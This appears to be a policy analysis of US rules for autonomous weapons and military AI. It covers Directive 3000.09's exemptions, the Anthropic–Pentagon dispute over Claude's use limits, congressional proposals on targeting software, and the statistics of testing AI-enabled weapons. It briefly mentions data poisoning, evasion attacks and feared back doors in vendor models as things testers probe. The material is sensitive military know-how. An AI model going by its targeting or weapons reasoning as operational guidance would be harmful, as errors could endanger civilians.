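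One argument for binding rules is that the American directive is a policy rather than a law. The department can reissue it without a vote in Congress, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. Some Americans therefore want Congress to require a human decision by statute. The Senate committee's draft bill would stop a future secretary from deleting the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would still let a weapon select its own targets. A treaty could also bind other countries that joined it, whereas an American review cannot stop another country from building a badly tested weapon.

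Opponents reply that the states of most concern would refuse to join a treaty or would cheat. Cheating would be hard to detect, since a software update could turn a drone that waits for its operator's approval into one that does not. This is a serious problem for enforcement, but a treaty could still restrain governments that intended to comply. Those governments would need many of the same procedures, including tests to find out whether a weapon is too unpredictable to be legal.

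The November conference did not produce the mandate to negotiate a treaty that the advocates wanted. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states there as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument. Its worldwide count, as Edwards reported, was 130 supporters, which must include states outside the convention. But the convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States and Russia helped block the mandate. The United States favored voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

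On November 21 the parties instead gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide afterward whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. For at least two more years, the main limits on American weapons will come from the existing law of war and the department's own rules.

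### Delay also costs lives

The Trump administration considers the procedures too burdensome. In NSPM-11, the White House wrote that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" while competitors kept building and using autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The administration expects AI to protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. If the administration is right, people can die when the military holds back a good weapon, as well as when it releases a bad one.

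If an automated gun would save two soldiers a month at bases under drone attack, testing it for another six months would lead to 12 more deaths. The delay would be worthwhile only if the tests were likely to prevent a failure that would do more harm. Officials may also have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve the gun and it shoots down an airliner, an inquiry will name them, but nobody is likely to investigate them if soldiers die because the gun arrived late.

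The argument assumes that the gun would save two soldiers a month, but no one knows that until someone has tested it. The gun might instead fire at friendly helicopters. The example also favors critics of review. Many supervised defensive weapons are already exempt from senior approval, so most of their avoidable delay probably comes from ordinary buying and testing. The case for speed is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets near civilians, because a mistake could kill the people that greater precision is supposed to protect.

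The department's leaders have embraced this view. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" in the title of its subsection on responsible AI. A spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). At Quantico in September, Hegseth announced that the Autonomous Warfare Command would become the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

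Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That seems right about the priorities, but the order retains testing and states that commanders remain accountable. The order's supporters could reasonably claim to want the same protection in less time. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the current delay comes from paperwork rather than testing.

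### The Anthropic dispute

These views came into conflict in early 2026 over Claude, which is not a weapon but a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

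In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

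Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems (the most capable general models) "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that such weapons need guardrails "which don't exist today". This comes close to directly contradicting the commission's judgment, at least for weapons built on models like Claude. But he also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, and he did not ask for a permanent ban. He said the department had not accepted his offer to work on their reliability.

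The statement contains no test results, so readers have to take the claim about reliability largely on the company's word. Anthropic did know a good deal about how its own model fails, and in January Amodei had told the department that the proposed limits were based on that knowledge. The claim also covers fewer systems than it might seem to, because a small program trained to recognize three types of radar is very different from a general language model, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

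The department answered that the law and its own policy already governed such uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Lieber Institute article notes that OpenAI, a competitor, then reached an agreement that referred to the existing policy requirements for human control.

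There is a good argument for this answer. Unless exempt or granted a waiver, any autonomous weapon built around Claude would have to pass realistic tests and two reviews by senior officials. If Amodei was right about Claude's reliability, the tests should reveal the problem and the officials should refuse approval. A supplier's veto would then add little safety while giving a private company a say in military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibited use.

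Yet "lawful" covers only part of what the commission promised. A lawful use can still depend on an unreliable machine, and the directive requiring reliability is a policy that the department can change. Parnell's wording also left much open. For example, it might well allow the radar-hunting drone, since a commander decides to launch it. The two sides may have disagreed more about who should have the power to rule out weapons than about which weapons they wanted in the near future.

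On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The law he relied on allows the secretary to exclude suppliers when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. In a memorandum justifying the decision, Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or back doors. Michael's office also helps approve autonomous weapons before development, so his doubts about black boxes are relevant well beyond Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of its kind. If the department's testing could miss hidden faults in Claude, it could also miss them in a replacement.

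Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the secretary's powers. She found no evidence that Anthropic could change or shut down a deployed model. She also noted that the government had not explained in its record why the department's own tests before deployment would miss drift or hidden biases. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

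On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear concerns future versions of Claude, so it is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed one.

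At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same unpredictability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. By June, the department had completed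 about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

The lawsuits are about the penalty, so they are unlikely to settle whether Claude could safely guide a weapon. In June, while the lawsuits were pending, the White House ordered agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. It also told them to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, subject to limited waivers. The policy has a sound military reason, since a unit must not lose its software in the middle of a battle. But if suppliers can no longer set conditions on use, the department's reviewers have to catch more of the problems that a supplier might have warned about.

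### Five points of disagreement

The four positions rest on different answers to five questions, some of fact and some of principle.

1. Do the procedures cover the weapons and software that matter? Defenders of the system rely on ordinary testing and legal review to catch whatever never reaches senior officials. Reformers worry most about software that shapes the choice of target but counts as something other than an autonomous weapon.
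2. Can testing predict how a learned system will behave in conditions that nobody tried? The case for the procedures needs the answer to be largely yes, and so does the case for speeding them up. Amodei and the ICRC both regard unpredictability as a reason to keep some weapons out of use.
3. How much can a lawyer establish before a weapon is used? The American delegation presents legal review as one of the safeguards that make new treaty rules unnecessary. That argument is weaker if a review can establish only that some lawful use exists.
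4. Does human judgment during use make up for what the earlier checks miss? The United States relies heavily on commanders and operators here, while Mako and Al-Thani point to reports that Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each target. There is also the question of principle, whether a person should have to make every decision to kill even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.
5. Will the department follow its own rules when they are inconvenient, and can anyone make it do so? Supporters trust the chain of command and the department's staff. Advocates of a treaty or a statute want a rule that the department cannot waive for itself.

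## Which weapons and software the approval process leaves out

The two senior reviews apply to far fewer weapons than the rest of Directive 3000.09 does. The 2023 text limits them through exclusions and exemptions. An exclusion puts a category of weapons or software outside the whole directive, including its rules on testing, controls and human judgment. An exemption removes only the need for senior officials' approval, so the other rules still apply.

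### The exclusions

Seven categories fall outside the directive. The department gave no reasons in the text, so most of the reasons below are inferences.

| Outside the directive | Probable reason |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace capabilities | Other department policies govern them |
| Unarmed platforms, whether or not a person controls them | They cannot attack anything themselves |
| Unguided munitions | They go where someone aims them and select nothing |
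| Munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire | A person steers them to the target |
| Mines | Separate treaty rules and policies cover them |
| Unexploded ordnance | It is leftover ammunition that nobody is now using |
| Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems | A self-driving supply truck or a planning program does not itself apply force |

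Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters he believed the 2012 directive, like the revision, had left out cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that several other policies govern them and that the department saw no need to add a requirement. That is a reasonable way to avoid duplication if the other policies require equally rigorous review. A program that chooses which networks to disable could cut off a hospital's power, and Directive 3000.09 would not require senior officials to consider that risk beforehand.

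Some exclusions depend on how a device is classified. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine waited on the seabed, listened for a submarine and released a homing torpedo at it. That comes close to selecting and engaging a target without an operator, but the directive excludes mines. It also excludes unarmed scout drones, even if their software finds a target and sends the coordinates to an artillery crew.

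### The exemptions

Four kinds of weapon come under the directive but do not need senior review.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which the weapon is meant to act autonomously | An operator selects the targets |
| Supervised autonomous weapons defending bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard | Materiel targets; local defense against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers | People may not be able to approve each shot in time |
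| Supervised autonomous weapons defending deployed drones and uncrewed vessels | Materiel targets | The weapon is defensive and an operator can stop it |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jammers | Materiel targets | A mistake is less likely to kill anyone |

The case for exempting base and ship defenses is strong during a missile attack. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers the last 10 miles to a ship in one minute. If 10 missiles arrive together, an operator who must approve every shot has six seconds for each.

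The limit to "materiel" targets does not fully protect people, because materiel means equipment, which can have people inside it. The two allied jets that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 were presumably materiel, and so is an airliner that a radar misidentifies as a bomber. The testing rules that still apply to exempt weapons matter because these weapons can kill people by mistake.

The exemption for weapons that protect drones is harder to justify. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming, so a supervised gun guarding an uncrewed boat could be exempt even if a single slow vessel were approaching and the operator had several minutes to decide. The gun would also have no crew to protect. The department may have reasoned that an operator with that much time can easily intervene, but the operator could also use that time to approve the shot.

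A weapon that fits none of these exemptions can still skip the senior reviews through a waiver. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who sign approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive's testing rules would still apply, but the directive sets no expiration date for waivers.

### Where semi-autonomous ends

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably covers the most weapons, because it includes many ordinary homing missiles. After launch, such a missile's seeker looks for a target within a limited area called the "acquisition basket". The directive treats the missile as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only their selected targets are in the basket when the seeker switches on.

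This works well for a missile that flies for 30 seconds toward a lone warship, but less well as flights get longer and seekers search wider areas, because the operator knows less about what the weapon will find. The hypothetical radar-hunting drone, which searches a wide area for up to 40 minutes, is an extreme case.

An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, without picking out each vehicle. In Just Security, Noah Tan tested this definition with the example of a drone swarm. A brigade launches the swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

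A tank driving at 25 miles an hour can be more than eight miles away after 20 minutes. If it could have gone in any direction, the search area is over 200 square miles. That area might contain tanks from other units, friendly tanks or a burned-out wreck with people sheltering beside it. Tan wrote that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original selection. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the first target was responsible.

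The operator's selection is most sensibly read as covering only those particular tanks. Drones that had tracked each tank continuously since the selection would still be attacking what the operator chose. If the drones instead arrived at an empty field and searched for anything resembling a tank, they would be choosing from a type of target, and under the directive a type is not a specific group. The directive does not specify how long a selection lasts, or whether a group still counts as one after its members separate. A weapon must stop or consult its operator if it cannot carry out the commander's intentions, but this rule only partly settles the matter, because the commander may have intended the drones to pursue the tanks wherever they went.

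A more common problem may be weapons that can act without human approval but are set to require it, as Anduril's Altius reportedly is. Tan notes that military policy alone can keep such a weapon in the semi-autonomous category. The Altius would become an autonomous weapon, with no change to its hardware, if a software update removed the approval step or crews were ordered to stop using that step.

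Directive 3000.09 requires senior review for a weapon with both modes and for a non-autonomous weapon that engineers have modified to act autonomously. Combatant commanders must also ensure that, without specific approval, nobody uses or alters an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. On paper, a unit cannot switch the Altius to autonomous operation without approval.

The exemption's weakness is the word "intended". It covers weapons with no mode in which they are *intended* to function autonomously, and the test in the directive's flowchart is whether a weapon is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. If a service buys a drone with an autonomous mode and declares that it will never use that mode, it could argue that no senior review is necessary. Crews would then have a weapon whose most dangerous function no senior official had considered. They would also have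 a strong reason to want that function, because an enemy can jam the radio link that carries an operator's consent.

After an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell which mode a drone was in. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Its manufacturer, STM, says an operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. Tan recounts that forces in Libya used the drones against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator, and that some analysts concluded the drones were fully autonomous, which STM disputes. The department would have better access to its own weapons, but its investigators would still need records of who approved each target and which software was running.

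### Why targeting software is outside the review

A decision-support system is outside the directive because it is not a weapon system. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of that term, which covers a weapon and the related equipment it needs. A missile battery's fire-control computer would therefore come under the directive, but Maven presumably does not, because it serves many units and does not fire weapons. Even if Maven were covered, it would not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as people approve the targets and order the strikes.

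Suppose engineers train a program to recognize rocket launchers in aerial images. If they install it in a drone that attacks whatever the program finds, three senior officials must approve the drone before development and three before fielding. If they install the same program on a server, where it lists 200 suspected launchers for officers to approve and aircraft to bomb, neither review is required. An error in the program could kill many more people in the second case. The department treats the cases differently because an officer can reject a bad suggestion, but this protects civilians only if the officer has the time and information to recognize one. At a September 2026 hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

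Other rules do govern this software. Commanders who act on its suggestions must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, and the department's five ethical principles cover its AI generally. Ordinary rules for buying, testing and securing software also apply. These rules could be demanding in practice, but none requires the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries to decide whether a program that recommends targets is good enough to use in war.

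A department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that operators and their commanders, rather than the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. This is correct about responsibility, but it does not establish that the software is accurate. The official also cited the directive to support the claim that autonomous capabilities have always had an operator "in the loop", but the directive does not require one. It permits weapons that select their own targets once a person has activated them, and it does not cover most targeting software.

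### Should the whole chain count as the weapon?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think the department is looking for autonomy in the wrong place. They argue that the decision to strike is moving into the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and assigns drones to attack them, though people tend to picture an autonomous weapon as a drone. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

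Their argument is strongest when no single part of the chain looks like an autonomous weapon. For example, one program might spot a truck, another might assign a drone to it, and the drone might fly to the coordinates and explode. The drone doesn't select the target, and neither program fires anything. But if no person has to approve the attack at any point, the three together have selected and engaged a target. A reviewer who examined only the drone would find a simple guided munition. The department could already treat the whole arrangement as one weapon system, but it would help to say so in the directive.

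Bondar and Mande also cite the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A typical strike with one small drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, so armies that want to fly thousands of drones at once have a strong reason to hand more of the coordination to software. Bondar and Mande support this and want the US military to start experimenting with autonomy now. They see a wider definition as a way to bring the most important software under proper assurance.

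Their proposed definition is narrower than their explanation of it. The definition would still apply only to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would leave out a version of Maven that can only make suggestions. But they also write that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include Maven and much other software, such as weather models, fuel planners and translation programs, which can all contribute to a decision to attack.

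The main objection to treating the whole chain as the weapon is that the approval process would then cover too much. Software teams may update a planning tool every month. If 50 such tools each needed senior approval for every update, officials would face 600 decisions a year, and would either sign without reading or delay everything. Some of the delayed tools would protect civilians. For example, a program that warns planners when a target is close to a hospital would need approval because it also influences the use of force, just as a program that recommends targets does.

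The objection is a good reason not to send every tool to senior officials, but it doesn't justify exempting them all. The department could separate tools by what they do and how much harm an error could cause. A program that nominates people or buildings for attack would get close scrutiny before use and after major changes, while the fuel planner would go through ordinary software testing. General-purpose models would be harder to sort because the same model can summarize supply reports and rank targets, so reviewers would have to approve particular uses rather than the whole model. Tan raises a similar difficulty about "agentic" systems, meaning AI that plans and carries out several steps by itself, because it is unclear where they fit in the present categories.

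### The House proposal

Members of Congress have proposed a version of this approach. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would give the defense secretary a year to update the department's policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies would have to govern AI meant to recommend or support operational decisions about using force, or to "materially influence" them. The draft mentions operational planning, target development, recommendations to attack, and "weaponeering", which means choosing the munition and how to use it.

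The department would sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use. It would set rules for each category on approval, testing, training, human override and record-keeping, and periodically reexamine approved systems. Low-risk tools could have light requirements, which would address much of the worry about ordinary planning software.

However, the draft leaves the hardest choices to the department, which could comply with either strict or permissive rules. It does not specify who must approve a targeting program, and it would allow the secretary to put the rules for decision support in a separate policy with no senior review. It also calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after changes to their software, data or setting, and would not require the department to suspend anything while it writes the new rules.

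The reporting requirement is firmer. Twice a year through 2032, the department would have to tell Congress which systems and uses it had reviewed under the updated policies, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. The reports would give lawmakers much of the information now missing about completed reviews, but the draft does not require the department to publish it.

The section just before this one, however, would speed up the adoption of AI. It would set up a framework for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms, aiming to do so within 30 days of their public release. The framework would have to follow existing testing and security rules. But a general-purpose model could reach many offices within a month, and someone would then have to notice when officers began using it to choose targets.

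*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, calling the plan to extend the directive a "big change." Clark said the department had used AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran, and that the proposal would require some governance of those tools. He said conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise who check one another's work. An AI system may weigh the same factors, but finding out how it reached its answer is almost impossible.

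Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also warned against unnecessary controls on AI, and thought the challenge would be to loosen controls in time as the technology improves. His concern is a good reason for the regular reexamination in the House draft, which would let officials relax a rule once they had evidence that a tool worked.

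Outside groups wanted Congress to do more. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found important gaps in the bills then before Congress. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust safeguards in the defense act. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate committee's draft would write the existing review process into law. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, and on December 8 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two chambers' versions. The subcommittee's proposal will bind the department only if it is in the version that becomes law.

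### How much the senior review reaches

Judging by public sources, the senior review covers only a small part of the AI the military uses. It leaves out the two best-known examples, Maven and Claude, because they count as decision support. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war with Iran. The directive also excludes cyber tools, and it exempts from the review drones that wait for an operator to choose the target and supervised guns that defend ships.

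The approval process therefore applies mainly to offensive weapons that choose their own targets. Tan found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous one, but also no statement from the department directly denying it. Some projects could produce such weapons, including Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

Even a published count of reviews from before 2023 would be hard to interpret. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a research organization, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive required a review for certain systems but did not explain how to start one, so developers did not necessarily know whom to ask. The 2023 revision fixed that problem but did not bring targeting software into the process. For most military AI, the commission's confidence therefore has to depend on ordinary testing, legal review and the judgment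 of the people who use it.

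## What testing can and cannot show about an AI-enabled weapon

Testers can learn a good deal about how an AI-enabled weapon performs in the conditions they have tried. It is harder to judge how much a commander can infer from those results about the next battle, and much of the disagreement over the commission's claim is about that question.

### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers use developmental tests to check whether a system meets its technical specification. A contract might require a target recognizer to find 95 percent of enemy radars of a certain type from two miles away.

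Operational testers watch typical users try out the weapon. They judge whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the weapon (effectiveness) and, separately, whether troops can keep it working and use it safely (suitability). They also assess whether the weapon survives attack, including hacking, and how well it destroys its targets.

Traditionally, a weapon goes to the troops once it passes operational testing and back to the engineers if it fails. But engineers keep retraining AI on new data, so recognition software that finished operational testing in May could be back in development in June.

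*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study that the Air Force requested, identified the lack of a clear line between the two stages as one of its main concerns. The committee found that the service tested AI mostly through "ad hoc and bespoke" processes and had not yet bought modern AI through a major acquisition program. It thought the basic principles of systems engineering still applied, but concluded in the third chapter, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, that the Department of the Air Force (DAF) had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. One speaker told the committee that the service's testers were "not classically trained" for this work.

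The committee relied on briefings from test officials and case studies such as Maven, so its findings describe the institution better than they describe any particular weapon. They describe the Air Force two years after the commission expressed confidence in existing procedures.

### The rules written for AI since then

The Department of Defense filled part of the gap in December 2024 with *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E wrote. The manual sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition route.

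The manual's most useful requirement is an independent test set that the developers never see. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another and measure it on a shared test set. The independent set must have no examples in common with these three, represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

If every picture used to train the imagined radar-hunting drone showed a radar in a desert, its recognizer may have learned to detect sand. It would still score well on test pictures from the same collection, because they would contain sand too. A hidden test set with radars in snow and forest would expose the mistake.

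Testers must also attack the AI itself. They try *evasion* (manipulating its inputs so that it gives a wrong answer) and *data poisoning* (corrupting the data it learns from). They must check whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for. After the system is fielded, they must support monitoring that can detect changes in the incoming data and restore an earlier version if performance drops. The program manager has to decide in advance what will trigger new tests.

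Independent testers often struggle to examine the inner workings of a model that a company has built. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of whom worked at DOT&E, wrote that many of the test methods AI researchers are developing are inadequate for the department's programs, because one organization develops the system and another tests it. Under the manual, program managers must give testers access to the training data and technical specifications, and testers are to help write that access into the contract. A program office that signs the contract before planning for testing may not have the right to that access.

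The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate, leaving both to a risk assessment for each program. It also excludes generative AI, which includes language models like Claude, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. DOT&E intends to add both techniques when test procedures mature. The general rules in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) still require operational testing of such systems. But in 2026 the Department of Defense was negotiating over the use of Claude without AI-specific operational test procedures for that type of model, which gives some support to Anthropic's position.

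Developmental testers have separate guidance, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The Department of Defense (2025) followed it in September with a guidebook on autonomous systems. On its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the department's office responsible for developmental testing describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

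NSPM-11 set a deadline of October 3, 2026 for standard AI test methods, but none appears to have become public by early December. The White House ordered a review of the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may remain classified. It also told officials to plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

A simple formula shows how much testing a claim of high reliability requires. Let *R* be the probability that a weapon works in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it works *n* times in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. Testers want to be able to say, with confidence *C*, that the weapon's reliability is at least *R*. They need enough trials that a weapon with lower reliability would have at most a 1 − *C* chance of getting through them all without failing:

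*Rⁿ* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up

For 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1. The testers need 299 trials without a single failure.

| Reliability to be shown | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence |
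|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Each nine added to the reliability target, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, requires about 10 times as many trials. If the weapon fails once, testers need 473 trials in all to show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. Even 99 percent reliability may not be enough, because a force that launched 1,000 such drones should expect about 10 failures.

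The 95 percent confidence figure means that a weapon below the required standard would pass the test by luck no more than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the weapon is reliable. If a company submitted 20 different bad drones, one might well pass.

Live trials of expensive weapons rarely come close to these numbers. In fiscal 2025 the Navy fired three test shots of the AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on radars, at simulated air defenses in California. Only one succeeded, according to FlightGlobal's report on DOT&E's findings. Even three successes would have shown, at 95 percent confidence, only that the missile worked more than 37 percent of the time.

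That comparison is a little unfair because testers have other evidence. Engineers can test a rocket motor on a stand and use physics to predict how it will behave at temperatures they did not try. They can also run a target recognizer on thousands of recorded images in an afternoon, so requiring 2,995 trials of the software alone is not unreasonable. But they have less physics to help them predict how a learned recognizer will behave in conditions they did not test. It may identify a truck correctly from two angles and fail at an angle in between.

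The number of recorded images also overstates the number of independent tests. A drone that films one parked truck for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images, but a perfect score on them shows only that the recognizer can identify that one truck on that one afternoon.

Testing a weapon under many conditions multiplies the number of trials needed. For example, performance might depend on six factors: terrain, weather, light, viewing angle, type of target and type of enemy countermeasure. With four levels of each, such as desert, forest, town and snow for terrain, there would be 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. Showing 99 percent reliability separately in each combination would take 4,096 × 299 trials, or about 1.2 million.

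No one tests a weapon under every possible condition. Most weapons do not need such testing, because their performance usually changes gradually from one condition to the next. For a learned system, testers have to find out whether performance changes gradually too.

### Why an accurate detector can flag many civilians

A weapon can also have a low error rate and still make a large share of its errors on civilians. Suppose a detector flags 99 percent of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian vehicles (its false-alarm rate). If a road carries 50 civilian vehicles for each military one, the detector will, on average, wrongly flag 50 civilian vehicles for every military vehicle it misses.

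| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Total | 149 | 4,951 | 5,100 |

Of the 149 vehicles that the detector flags, 50 are civilian, or about a third. The detector has performed exactly as specified, but there are so many civilian vehicles that the 1 percent it wrongly flags is a large number compared with the military ones.

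On a test range with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, only about 1 percent of the vehicles a detector flagged would be civilian. On a road with 500 civilian vehicles for each military one, more than 80 percent of the vehicles flagged by the same detector would be civilian.

DoD Manual 5000.101 calls for three standard measures. In this example, *recall*, another name for sensitivity, is 99 percent whatever the mix of vehicles. *Precision*, the share of flagged vehicles that are military, falls from 99 percent on the range to 66 percent on the road. *Accuracy*, the share of all vehicles that the detector classifies correctly, is 99 percent on the road, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 98 percent there. A commander can learn almost nothing about the danger to civilians from a test report that gives accuracy alone, and a precision figure is useful only with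 the mix of vehicles it was calculated for.

A second sensor can help a great deal. If the weapon also checked each vehicle's radio signal, with the same error rates, an average of only 0.5 of the 5,000 civilian vehicles would pass both checks, along with 98 of the military ones. But this calculation assumes that a civilian vehicle misidentified by the camera is no more likely than any other to be misidentified by the signal check. Suppose the signal check also misidentified half of the civilian vehicles that the camera did, perhaps because they were army surplus trucks with old army radios. Then 25 civilian vehicles would pass both checks and make up a fifth of all flagged vehicles. Testers therefore have to measure how often both sensors misidentify the same vehicle, rather than multiply their separate error rates.

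Whether these errors lead to deaths depends on what happens after the system flags a target. A patient operator with a good camera may reject most of the 50 false alarms, whereas an autonomous drone would attack them. The share of mistakes the law could tolerate is a matter for the legal review.

### From the test range to the battlefield

The trial numbers above hold only if combat resembles the test. Differences between the two can arise in at least four ways.

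A weapon may be used in conditions that were rare or missing in its tests. For example, an object-recognition system that is right 99.5 percent of the time in desert and 80 percent of the time in snow would average about 98.5 percent if 95 percent of its trials took place in desert and the rest in snow. Anyone who saw only the average would not know that the system would be right just 80 percent of the time in a winter war. The National Academies committee considered it a certainty that deployed models would meet conditions missing from their training data and "behave in unanticipated ways". This claim is about models in general and does not establish how often such behavior will matter, which depends on whether the model meets something like an unfamiliar kind of cloud, which may be harmless, or an unfamiliar kind of ambulance, which could lead to disaster.

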